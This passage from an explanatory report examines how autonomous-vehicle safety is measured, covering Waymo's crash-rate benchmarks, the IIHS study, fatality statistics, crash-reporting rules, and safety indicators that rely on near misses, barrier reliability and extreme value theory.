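A sceptical reader can undo this step. Without the correction, the human benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's reduction is then 74%, and the number of crashes avoided falls from 841 to about 514. The effect varies by city:

| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million | Human benchmark | Reduction | Reduction without the correction |
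|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 58% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 85% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 49% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 76% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 81% |

Removing the correction altogether is too harsh, since people certainly don't report some injury crashes. But the 32% is a national estimate from several sources, and Waymo acknowledges that the figure has no straightforward confidence interval and may not fit every city. A plausible error in the estimate could move the Los Angeles result by several percentage points, but it could not make Waymo's rate equal to the human rate in any of the five cities.

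### Robotaxis with nobody inside

A robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger has no occupants who could be injured. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in the state were driven without a passenger.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared federal reports on 167 driverless crashes with a national sample of crashes involving human drivers, to estimate how much empty cars affect the difference in severity. Somebody was hurt in 66% of the human-driver crashes and 28% of the driverless ones, a gap of about 38 percentage points. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44%, which narrows the gap to 22 points. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the difference.

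That 42% applies to the chance of an injury once a crash has happened, not to Waymo's advantage per mile. If all of Waymo's crashes had injured people as often as the occupied ones in Jang's sample, Waymo's rate would rise from 0.67 to about 1.04 per million miles, and the reduction would fall from 82% to 72%. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would be 59%. These figures are approximate because Jang's sample also includes cars from Cruise, and trips with passengers may follow different routes at different times.

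Analysts should make this adjustment when measuring how well the software drives, but not when measuring how many people are hurt per mile, because an empty car puts fewer people at risk. Empty trips can also add traffic, however.

Air-bag deployments avoid both problems. Waymo says its air bags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and it does not adjust this benchmark for unreported crashes. Per million miles, its cars were in 0.29 crashes that set off an air bag in any vehicle, compared with 1.61 for human drivers. That is also an 82% reduction, and it is better evidence than the injury figure because it needs fewer assumptions.

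Another possible explanation is that Waymo's cars are newer than most. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re tested this with liability claims over 25 million miles. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims. Against all human-driven cars, the reductions were 88% and 92%, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference in claims.

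### The IIHS study

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The paper dealt with unreported crashes in the opposite way to Waymo, leaving the human rate as the police recorded it and removing the robotaxi crashes that people would not normally report.

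The researchers started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and merged duplicates to get 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, and those that weren't really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car. For each of the 736 that remained, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no well-known company name. They accepted any answer that two of the three researchers gave independently and discussed the rest.

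The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents (22%), 64 of which involved a driverless Waymo car. Those 64 crashes over about 50 million miles give a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 crashes per million miles, based on 222 billion miles in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

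| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate per million | Human rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |

In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate according to the study, and 4% higher according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, apparently because of rounding. Waymo had only two crashes there, too few to show that it was worse than human drivers. The Poisson interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2, so the true rate could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo's later figures for Austin cover 38 times as many miles and show 84% fewer injury crashes, although that comparison uses Waymo's own benchmark.

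The mix of cities makes almost no difference to the overall result. Waymo's miles were concentrated in Phoenix and San Francisco, while 41% of the human miles were in Los Angeles, so Waymo could have looked better just by driving in safer cities. But if each area's human crash rate is weighted by Waymo's miles there, human drivers would have had about 192 crashes, compared with Waymo's 64, a reduction of 67%.

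The comparison with human drivers depends heavily on the judgement about which crashes people would report. Teoh and colleagues began with 372 incidents involving driverless Waymo cars. Counting all of them would give a rate of 7.4 per million miles, 83% higher than the human rate. Counting only the 25 they marked "yes" for whether people would report them would give 0.5 per million miles, 88% lower than the human rate.

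Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against a field in the federal reports that indicates whether police were involved. Police were involved in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the "no" cases. These percentages imply police involvement in about 180 of the 736 incidents, compared with the 159 that the researchers counted, which suggests that they counted too few robotaxi crashes. They read the percentages as a sign that they had counted too many, which would make their result cautious. If the same percentages apply to Waymo's driverless cars, police were involved in about 83 incidents instead of the 64 in the study, and the reduction is 59%. Police may come to a minor bump because the car has no driver, so 83 is probably too high, but even with 83 incidents Waymo would have a much lower rate than human drivers.

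The choice of comparison area also affects the result. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the human rate in the IIHS study is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes raises the IIHS rate to about 1.87, but Waymo's benchmark is still more than three and a half times as high. Geography probably explains much of the remaining difference. Waymo gives the most weight to the districts where its cars drive most, while the IIHS area includes Oakland and other surrounding places. Against the corrected IIHS rate, Waymo's current 0.67 would be a 64% reduction instead of the 90% it reports for San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark more closely matches the streets its cars use, but it is high enough to be worth checking, which outside researchers can do because Waymo publishes the crash counts and mileage for each small area.

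Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars drove into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than people did. This figure rests on two Waymo crashes and on descriptions that the companies wrote, which can mislead a reader about which vehicle struck the other. Jang had a language model read the narratives of 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, and the model agreed in only 7. Jang therefore used the contact records instead of the narratives for a separate test of rear-end crashes, which also favored the automated cars. They struck another vehicle about 0.12 times for every time another vehicle struck them, compared with a ratio of 1 for human drivers.

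The finding that other drivers ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often is weaker, because its 95% interval includes the possibility of no difference. Waymo's rate of crashes involving cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but it is based on only three crashes, so the interval runs from 62% lower to almost four times as high.

### Serious injuries and deaths

Waymo reports that its cars had three crashes with a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 its benchmark implies for human drivers. Because the count is only three, the interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case "unknown" if it can't obtain the report before publication, so the count could rise later.

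Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths. It says its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. By early October 2026, its cars had been involved in three known fatal crashes. In January 2025, a person driving a Tesla caused a pile-up in San Francisco that killed a 27-year-old man and involved an empty Waymo car, according to Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026). Later that year, a motorcyclist in Arizona died after hitting a Waymo car and falling into the road. In August 2026, a pedestrian died in a crash in Dallas that involved several vehicles. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

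The Dallas crash happened outside the five cities and after June, so only two of the three crashes occurred within the 271.3 million miles. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six over Waymo's distance. Waymo's count is a third of that, but a fleet with the same rate as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. The 95% interval for a count of two extends to 7.2, so it includes the six expected at the human rate.

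The human figure would pass 7.2 at about 327 million miles, a distance Waymo could have reached in autumn 2026 at its recent pace. If one more fatal crash occurred in these cities, the distance needed would rise to about 398 million miles. The result also depends on the baseline. RAND's national figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles implies about three deaths over Waymo's distance, which is statistically indistinguishable from two. RAND's figure counts people killed on all kinds of road, while the IIHS figure counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes on city streets.

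### Whether the average human driver is the right standard

Philip Koopman, an American engineer who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, has several objections to conclusions based on such rates. His *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* calls Waymo's statements that it is already saving lives "hype". He estimated that, at the deployment rates of the time, the company would need about 20 years without a death to show that its cars match the average human fatality rate. The fleet has since grown and now covers RAND's 275 million miles in less than a year and a half. His estimate is therefore out of date, but he is still right that the record of deaths alone can't yet show whether the cars match that rate.

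Waymo replies that it can learn about fatal crashes in other ways. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers in each simulation with the Waymo software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. As with Waymo's simulations of takeovers, the results depend on how the simulated people behave.

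Koopman makes a broader objection that would apply even if the average rate were certain. He argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that reducing total harm is "only the starting point". In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to an engineers' mailing list, he adds that public acceptance also depends on whether the vehicles drive negligently and whether they shift risk from one group of people to another. For example, a fleet could halve total injuries while injuring more cyclists, who would have good reason to object.

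Waymo's cars in Austin repeatedly passed stopped school buses. This supports his argument, because it added nothing to Waymo's injury rate even though a child could have been hurt. A human driver who did the same could not excuse it by citing a good accident record.

Waymo answers part of this objection by publishing results for different groups of road users. It reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. If those figures are right, the fleet is not protecting its passengers at the expense of people outside the car. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026 and judged that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them. Neither the figures nor the review covers dangerous behaviour that does not end in a crash.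 Waymo says it decides whether its cars are "safe enough" through its safety case before it releases new software, and that the comparison is not meant to settle that question.

Teoh and colleagues point out that the average is also an undemanding standard, because it includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be stricter, but nobody records how many miles they drive. Professional drivers are a more practical comparison. In 2026, the campaign group Open Plans and the Sam Schwartz Transportation Program compared Waymo with New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars. Miller (2026) quotes their claim that Waymo has a "significantly higher rate" of crashes with a serious injury or death.

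According to City Journal's *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?*, the claim is based on three Waymo crashes in 220 million miles and 16 crashes by the New York fleet in 1.75 billion miles. Waymo's rate is 1.5 times the New York fleet's. But if the two fleets were equally safe, Waymo would have at least three of the 19 crashes about 36% of the time, so the data don't support the word "significantly". There are far more data on injury crashes of any severity, for which Waymo's rate was 0.71 per million miles and the New York fleet's was 2.15.

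The New York figures also probably use a narrower definition of a serious injury than Waymo's, which would make Waymo look worse than it is in the comparison of serious crashes. The New York fleet has about 0.009 serious crashes per million miles, while Waymo's human benchmark for its own cities is 0.21, or 23 times as high. For injury crashes in general, the benchmark is less than twice the New York rate. Differences in driving are unlikely to explain both ratios.

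Koopman's remaining objection is that Waymo's results don't apply to other companies, and Teoh and colleagues agree. Tesla, for instance, had driven only 380,000 miles without a human supervisor by July 2026, according to Electrek. At Waymo's benchmark rate for Austin, where Tesla's service began, human drivers would average about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance and would have none 29% of the time. Even if Tesla's cars had no injury crashes, that would be weak evidence that they were safer than human drivers.

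### What companies must report

All of these comparisons depend on the crash reports that NHTSA requires under its Standing General Order. From 2021, companies had to report practically any contact that might have caused damage, along with more serious crashes. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 raised the threshold for property damage to roughly the level at which drivers must report a crash to the police. Analysts will have fewer trivial incidents to remove, but they cannot compare total crash counts from before and after that date, because a company's total could fall in the second half of 2025 with no change in how its cars drive. The order remains in use, and the data Jang analysed include crashes up to August 2026.

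The order does not require companies to report mileage, so an outside analyst can calculate a national rate only for a company that publishes its miles, and has to trust the company's figure. The IIHS study analyzes the data independently of Waymo, but its mileage and crash descriptions come from Waymo. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) concludes that inconsistent reporting leaves no common standard for comparing companies' safety claims.

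Some of the fields are also easy to misread. Waymo enters "none" as the type of driver when nobody is at the wheel, whereas Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that an analyst who selected only the reports marked "none" from 2021 to 2024 would get 455 Waymo incidents and one from any other company. Towing is also a misleading measure of severity, because operators tow cars that can't resume driving themselves, even after minor damage. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, and only the other vehicle in 159. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes seemed to make up ten times as large a share of the robotaxi record as of the human one, but none remained when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle.

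Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold parts of a report as confidential. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the narratives they read, and companies had blacked out some completely. The narrative is often the only place to find out what kind of crash occurred. Unredacted narratives can also leave out important facts. In Jang's sample, 18% of the crashes with an air-bag deployment looked too minor for a police report because the narrative didn't mention the air bag.

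In 2025 Tesla had the narratives of its robotaxi crashes withheld as confidential business information. In August of that year, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla because many of its crash reports had arrived several months after the crashes, although the order set deadlines of days. Tesla attributed the delay to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Late reports make a company's most recent crash rate look lower than it is, because the miles are counted before the crashes.

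CBT News quotes David Harkey, the president of IIHS, as saying that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". But he says the current data collection system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". His researchers want NHTSA to identify one main record for each crash, use the same injury scale as the police, and state whether the software, a person in the car or a remote operator was in control just before impact. They also want companies to report their mileage every month by place, with separate totals for supervised and driverless operation. An analyst could then calculate a crash rate from the latest files without reading hundreds of narratives.

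European rules require manufacturers to give a broader account of how a system performs than the American order does. Under EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, a manufacturer must notify the authorities of safety-critical events without delay and report every year on the system's performance in service. The annual report includes occasions when the system operated outside its operational design domain, as well as crashes. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping, requires manufacturers to monitor their systems in service and report critical incidents to the approval authority. But neither regulation requires a public file of individual crashes, so an outside researcher could not use these reports to repeat the IIHS study for a European fleet.

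## Tracking near misses and weakening safeguards

Even Waymo's 271 million driverless miles give only a very imprecise death rate, and most fleets are far too small to measure an injury rate. Their operators can instead track more common events, such as near misses or safeguard failures. These events may also reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt, but they are evidence about safety only if someone has shown how they relate to harm.

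### Linking near misses to harm

Near misses can fall while the risk that led to past injuries stays the same. Suppose the invented delivery robots had 400 near misses in the 10 million crossings during which they injured two people, or one injury for every 200 near misses. If they have only 200 near misses in the next 10 million crossings, an analyst might use that ratio to predict one injury. But if near misses fell because the robots braked earlier for cars, and both injuries were to cyclists the robots had failed to detect, the risk to cyclists would be unchanged.

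The ratio is also imprecise because it is based on only two injuries. Given the Poisson interval for that count, the true ratio could be anywhere from one injury per 56 near misses to one per 1,700. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) adds that it is difficult to ensure such a ratio stays stable.

*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) cites two conditions that Guo and colleagues proposed for using near-crashes to study distracted driving: the near-crashes and the crashes should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. Li and colleagues tested the correlation for hard braking on roads in California and Virginia. They took braking data from cars using Google's Android Auto for navigation and compared the rate of hard braking on each stretch of road with ten years of police-reported crashes. Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many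 stretches of road as crashes did.

Stretches of road with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, after adjustment for features such as road type, lanes and ramps, but the link was much stronger in Virginia (a coefficient of 0.23) than in California (0.02). If the model uses natural logarithms, a doubling of hard braking goes with 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. Using Virginia's coefficient for California would therefore greatly overestimate the drop in crashes to expect from less hard braking.

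Li and colleagues also describe a merge between two Californian freeways where cars brake hard more than 70 times as often as on the average freeway in the state. The merge had over 80 crashes in ten years. Under the model's coefficient for California, 70 times as much hard braking is associated with only about 9% more crashes. A ramp, which is a separate variable in the model, is associated with about 3.5 times as many.

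The braking data came from a recent month and the crashes from earlier years, so the study can only detect the effect of things that change slowly, such as road layout. It also compares roads rather than vehicles. A road where everybody brakes hard is probably dangerous, but a robotaxi that brakes harder than other cars on the same road might be avoiding more collisions or reacting to more false alarms. California's new reports on hard braking by test cars will therefore need to be compared with those cars' own crashes.

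### Deriving indicators from a safety case

A *safety performance indicator* is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, specify a metric, a threshold and an exposure for each indicator. For the delivery robots, the metric might be the number of near misses with cyclists, the threshold a maximum of five, and the exposure 100,000 crossings. Without a stated exposure, a growing fleet would eventually exceed the threshold even if each robot became safer.

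UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, attaches each indicator to a claim and treats a breach as evidence that the claim is false. The standard distinguishes lagging indicators, such as the number of accidents, from leading ones, such as the number of objects the software classifies with low confidence (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, 2026). *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that UL 4600 leaves the creator of the safety case to define "safe". A company could therefore make a weak claim and meet every indicator attached to it.

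Engineers often choose indicators by judgement, or because the data are available. *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023) proposes working through the safety case instead. For each claim, piece of evidence or assumption, engineers ask what could undermine it in service, then decide what to monitor and what result should trigger a review. The table shows part of the paper's example, a safety case for the software that detects objects around a driverless car.

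| Claim | What could undermine it | Trigger for a review |
|---|---|---|
| The software meets its safety requirement | It misses more pedestrians than it did in tests | Misses per 1,000 miles exceed the test rate by 10% |
| The tests cover the conditions of use | Conditions on the road differ from those predicted | Camera images fall outside the range of the test images |
| The test vehicle represents the vehicles in service | Somebody changes a sensor or processor | A notice of the modification |
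| The development process was sound | Somebody updates the software | A car runs a version that nobody has approved |

Some of these triggers require only a reliable record of what engineers have changed, and no driving data. They can reveal a gap in the safety case on the day of the change, before the car has driven long enough to have a near miss.

The trigger for missed pedestrians would cause many false alarms if the company applied it over short distances. Suppose the software missed two pedestrians per 1,000 miles in tests. A 10% increase would be 2.2, so three misses in 1,000 miles would trigger a review. Even if the software had not changed, it would miss three or more about 32% of the time. To reduce these false alarms to about 5%, the company would need to count misses over about 135,000 miles, in which it would expect about 270. Even then, it would detect a true 10% increase only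 about half the time.

A self-driving car can't count the pedestrians it fails to detect. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, give this example to show why engineers use proxies. The car can instead measure its software's uncertainty, or record conditions that affect its vision, such as weather, time of day and speed. But a network can be confident and wrong, so low uncertainty does not show that the car is detecting every pedestrian. Auditors can check recordings to see whether the proxy rises when the car misses more pedestrians.

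### How risk can rise without an accident

Denney and Pai illustrate the use of indicators with an aircraft that taxis itself along a wet runway at dusk. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from optical sensors, and a controller steers it along the centreline. The aircraft must avoid a lateral overrun, which means running off the side of the runway. An overrun could begin, for example, with dirt or water hiding the centreline markings.

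Several barriers reduce this risk. A *barrier* is a safeguard that stops a hazard from leading to harm. One disengages the neural network when its position estimate is no longer good enough. Another applies emergency braking if the aircraft has strayed too far from the centreline.

The barrier that disengages the network worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, so its estimated reliability is 24/32, or 0.75. After deployment, the operator wants aircraft to spend less time on the runway and allows them to stray further before the barrier acts. In the next 10 taxi operations, the barrier fails 4 times and works 6 times. Denney and Pai combine these results with the tests:

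(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 30/42 ≈ 0.714

They count a failure whenever the barrier fails to meet its original requirement, even if the operator has since relaxed that requirement. If the operator also relaxed the definition of a failure, the count might not rise at all.

The four failures also change the estimate of how often the markings are hidden. The barrier could only have failed if they were hidden, so Denney and Pai infer that this happened four times. This raises their estimate from 10 times in 200 operations (5%) to 14 in 210 (6.7%). Together, the two changes raise the estimated probability of an overrun by a factor of 1.49, from 1.60 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.39 × 10⁻⁵ per taxi operation.

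Most of this increase comes from the markings being hidden more often. The probability that the markings are hidden and the barrier fails rises from 0.05 × 0.25 to 0.067 × 0.286, a factor of 1.52. The markings contribute a factor of 1.33 and the barrier's lower reliability a factor of 1.14. An engineer who saw only the final ratio might spend money on the barrier when cleaning the runway would help more.

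The two updates also treat the other six operations inconsistently. One counts them as successes for the barrier, while the other counts them as operations in which the markings were visible and the barrier wasn't needed. If the barrier was needed only four times, it failed every time. Its estimated reliability then falls to 24/36, or 0.667, and the probability that the markings are hidden and the barrier fails rises to 1.8 times its original value, instead of 1.52 times. If the barrier was needed all ten times, the estimated frequency of hidden markings rises to 20/210, or 9.5%, and the probability of both failures rises to 2.2 times its original value. To avoid this, an operator should log each time a barrier is needed, as well as each time it fails.

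Suppose the operator now lets the aircraft stray further before emergency braking begins. Denney and Pai put the braking's reliability at about 0.96 after this change, and the estimated probability of an overrun rises to about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. That is 10 times the previous estimate and 15 times the original one, although no aircraft has left the runway.

The tenfold increase in failures implies that the braking was about 99.6% reliable before, so its reliability fell by 3.6 percentage points to 96%. The other barrier's reliability fell by the same amount, from 75% to 71.4%, but its failures became only 14% more common. An indicator for a very reliable barrier should therefore track its failure rate, because a large increase in failures can look like a small loss of reliability.

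This gradual departure from an approved level of risk is called *practical drift*. It happens when people relax safeguards to make a system work better or faster, see no accident, and come to treat the relaxed version as normal. Denney and Pai compare it to keeping up with traffic when everyone is speeding. They distinguish it from drift caused by changes in the operating environment, which can occur even if nobody relaxes the safeguards.

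An accident count is unlikely to reveal practical drift quickly. At the raised risk of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, fifteen times the original, the aircraft would complete 1,000 taxi operations without an overrun about 79% of the time, compared with 98% at the original risk. An observer who saw 1,000 safe operations would therefore have very little reason to suspect the increase.

Broad risk categories can also hide the change. Aviation assessors often place a risk in one of five bands for probability and one of five for severity. After the first barrier weakened, the overrun stayed in the "low" risk category despite the 49% increase. Denney and Pai suggest plotting the risk ratio over time so that several small increases show up as a trend.

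The figures are illustrative, and even the original risk might exceed a strict target. Denney and Pai mention a target of one overrun per million taxi operations and suppose that a tenth of operations take place in these conditions. Even if all the permitted overruns occurred in those operations, the limit for them would be one per 100,000, which is lower than the original estimate of 1.6 per 100,000.

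### Whether the threshold can detect a weaker barrier

The ratio of 1.49 comes from very little evidence. A barrier that still worked 75% of the time would have about a 22% chance of failing at least 4 times in 10 uses, so the four failures could easily be bad luck. Denney and Pai acknowledge that their software currently uses only the average estimates in the risk calculation, without the uncertainty around them.

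They also propose an indicator for this barrier of no more than 2 failures in 10 taxi operations. They set this threshold by adding one standard deviation to the estimated reliability of 0.75, which gives about 0.825, and requiring at least 8 successes in 10. Meeting the indicator therefore requires better performance than the barrier achieved in its tests.

If the barrier is needed in every operation and each use has a 25% chance of failure, the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 failures in 10 are 0.056, 0.188 and 0.282. The probability of a breach is

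1 − (0.056 + 0.188 + 0.282) ≈ 0.47

An unchanged barrier would breach its indicator in 47% of windows and would have a 96% chance of at least one breach over five windows. Engineers who investigated a few of these breaches and found nothing wrong might start to ignore the indicator, which would itself be a form of practical drift.

A longer window separates good barriers from bad ones more clearly. The table compares the proposed threshold with a threshold of 32 failures in 100 uses.

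| True reliability of the barrier | Chance of more than 2 failures in 10 | Chance of more than 32 failures in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7% | Below 0.1% |
| 75% | 47% | 4.5% |
| 60% | 83% | 94% |
| 50% | 95% | Above 99.9% |

The longer window delays detection of a weakening barrier. If the markings are hidden in 5% of taxi operations, the barrier will take about 2,000 operations to reach 100 uses, compared with 200 to reach the short window's 10. If its reliability fell to 50%, it would fail about 50 times before the long window ended. An operator could use both windows, with a stricter threshold for the short one that catches only a collapse in reliability. For example, if the barrier were still 75% reliable, more than 5 failures in 10 uses would occur by chance in about 2% of short windows.

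### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

An indicator can show that near misses have become more common without showing how many crashes to expect. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review, describes how researchers use extreme value theory to estimate that number. Hydrologists use the same branch of statistics to estimate the chance of a flood higher than any on record.

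For road traffic, the analyst usually starts with the time to collision, which is zero in a crash. The analyst keeps only the encounters in which this time fell below some threshold, and looks at how far below it each one went. If encounters become rarer in a regular way as the time gets shorter, the analyst can extend the pattern to zero to estimate how often crashes will happen.

The curve for this is the generalized Pareto distribution, which has a scale σ and a shape ξ. If the threshold is *c* seconds, the estimated share of near misses that reach zero is

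(1 + ξ*c*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Suppose the delivery robots had 200 encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds in one million crossings, and the fitted values are σ = 0.4 and ξ = −0.2. The expected share of these encounters that end in a collision is then (1 − 0.75)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. Ten million crossings would produce 2,000 such encounters and about two collisions.

This prediction depends heavily on the shape parameter ξ. With 200 near misses, the 95% range for ξ is roughly −0.31 to −0.09. The next table varies ξ within that range and adjusts σ to keep the average near miss the same.

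| Shape ξ | Scale σ | Predicted collisions in 10 million crossings |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.37 | 10 |
| −0.15 | 0.38 | 5.5 |
| −0.20 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| −0.25 | 0.42 | 0.2 |
| −0.30 | 0.43 | 0 |

The last row is zero because a curve with a negative shape parameter has an end point, which here falls just short of a collision. The model therefore gives collisions zero probability. The analyst could not rule out either zero or ten collisions from the 200 near misses alone.

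The theory therefore needs checking against real crashes. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, did this for five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds. They simulated the morning peak hour at each junction five times, measured the near misses and extrapolated from these to a yearly number of crashes. They compared the predictions with police records from 2021 to 2023, which contained one to eight crashes per junction.

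Liu and colleagues used two models of driver behaviour. One follows simple rules about speed and distance, and they ran it with its standard settings. The other is a neural network trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. They counted a prediction as correct if it fell within the 95% Poisson interval for the real crash rate.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Near misses from the neural network, each run fitted separately and the results averaged | 5 of 5 |
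| Near misses from the neural network, all runs combined before fitting | 3 of 5 |
| Near misses from the rule-based model | 0 of 5 |
| Crashes counted directly in the neural network's simulation | 0 of 5 |

The five correct predictions out of five are limited evidence for the method, because the intervals are very wide. For a junction with three crashes in three years, the interval runs from 0.21 to 2.92 crashes a year. Guessing 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also have been correct all five times. Stronger evidence is that the method's highest prediction, 4.25 crashes a year, was for the junction with the most crashes, which had 2.67 a year.

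The prediction also depends heavily on how the analyst handles the runs. At one junction, Liu and colleagues predicted 1.79 crashes a year when they fitted the runs separately and 0.01 when they combined them. They also scaled up from the morning peak to every hour of the year, although traffic at three in the morning is very different.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the rule-based model failed because they had not adjusted it to the five junctions. They note that earlier studies got useful predictions from the same model after adjusting it to local traffic. The times to collision of the model's vehicles fell into separate clumps instead of thinning out smoothly towards zero, which may have made the fit less accurate. At four of the five junctions, the fitted shape parameter was below −1, where the standard fitting method becomes unreliable.

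Counting simulated crashes directly gave the worst results. The neural network's simulation produced no crashes at some junctions and the equivalent of 47,304 a year at another. Its training data contained many near misses but hardly any crashes, so it had learned how drivers avoid crashes but not how they fail to avoid them.

Studies of real traffic have had mixed results. Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) observed 12 junctions for eight hours each and estimated the number of right-angle collisions. At seven of the 12 junctions, the estimate fell within the range implied by past crashes. The short observation period made the estimates very uncertain. *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, from the same line of research, found by simulation that an analyst needs a few weeks of observation.

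The sensors on an autonomous car can collect much more data, but not the crashes needed to test the predictions. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applied an extreme value model to recordings from Waymo's cars. The recordings contained no crashes, so the researchers checked whether the model predicted the number of near misses at different levels of severity. It predicted too many of the most severe and too few of the milder ones. If the same error extended to collisions, the model would overstate the crash rate, but that can't be checked without crashes in the data.

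Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed ways to reduce road testing and judged extreme value theory "very promising". They cite work by Åsljung and colleagues that needed far fewer miles than a standard test to produce collision estimates consistent with traffic statistics. But the estimates depended strongly on how the researchers measured the closeness of an encounter, and Betschinske and colleagues found no agreed criteria for choosing a measure. They concluded that none of the methods they reviewed could fully replace road testing.

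All of these methods assume that a crash is an extreme version of a near miss. This is plausible when two cars brake for each other slightly too late, but much less so when a robot doesn't detect a cyclist at all, because the encounter will be missing from the robot's own list of near misses. An independent camera could record it, but analysts should still estimate detection failures separately, because they may follow a different pattern.

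### Updating confidence in a safety case

Safety cases usually contain many claims that a company supported with tests before deployment. A breached indicator should reduce confidence in the claim it tracks, but it's not obvious by how much. Herd and colleagues propose a method based on subjective logic, a way of calculating with uncertain opinions. Each opinion about a claim consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one.

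With *r* results in favour of a claim and *s* against it, the three parts are

belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2)

disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

The 2 is a conventional starting weight. It makes the uncertainty equal to one when there is no evidence, and its effect shrinks as results accumulate.

Herd and colleagues use the example of software that helps a car recognize roadworks by detecting traffic cones. In tests, it detected 2,334 cones and missed 106. Belief in the claim about its performance is therefore 2,334/2,442, or 0.956. Disbelief is 0.043 and uncertainty is 0.001. They then raise the uncertainty to allow for doubts about the test data.

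While the car drives in a simulator, a monitor examines the camera images in windows of ten. An image counts as a violation if the software misses at least half of the cones within range. If one image in a window is a violation, belief that the indicator holds is 9/12 (0.75), disbelief is 1/12 (0.083), and uncertainty is 2/12 (0.167).

An ordinary update would add these ten results to the 2,440 from the tests. Without the extra uncertainty, belief in the claim would fall only from 0.9558 to 0.9556. Herd and colleagues want a violation to have an immediate effect, so they add a second step that moves some of the belief into disbelief, in proportion to the evidence of a violation. If the share moved equals the window's disbelief of 0.083, belief falls from 0.956 to about 0.876. Windows without violations then slowly raise it again.

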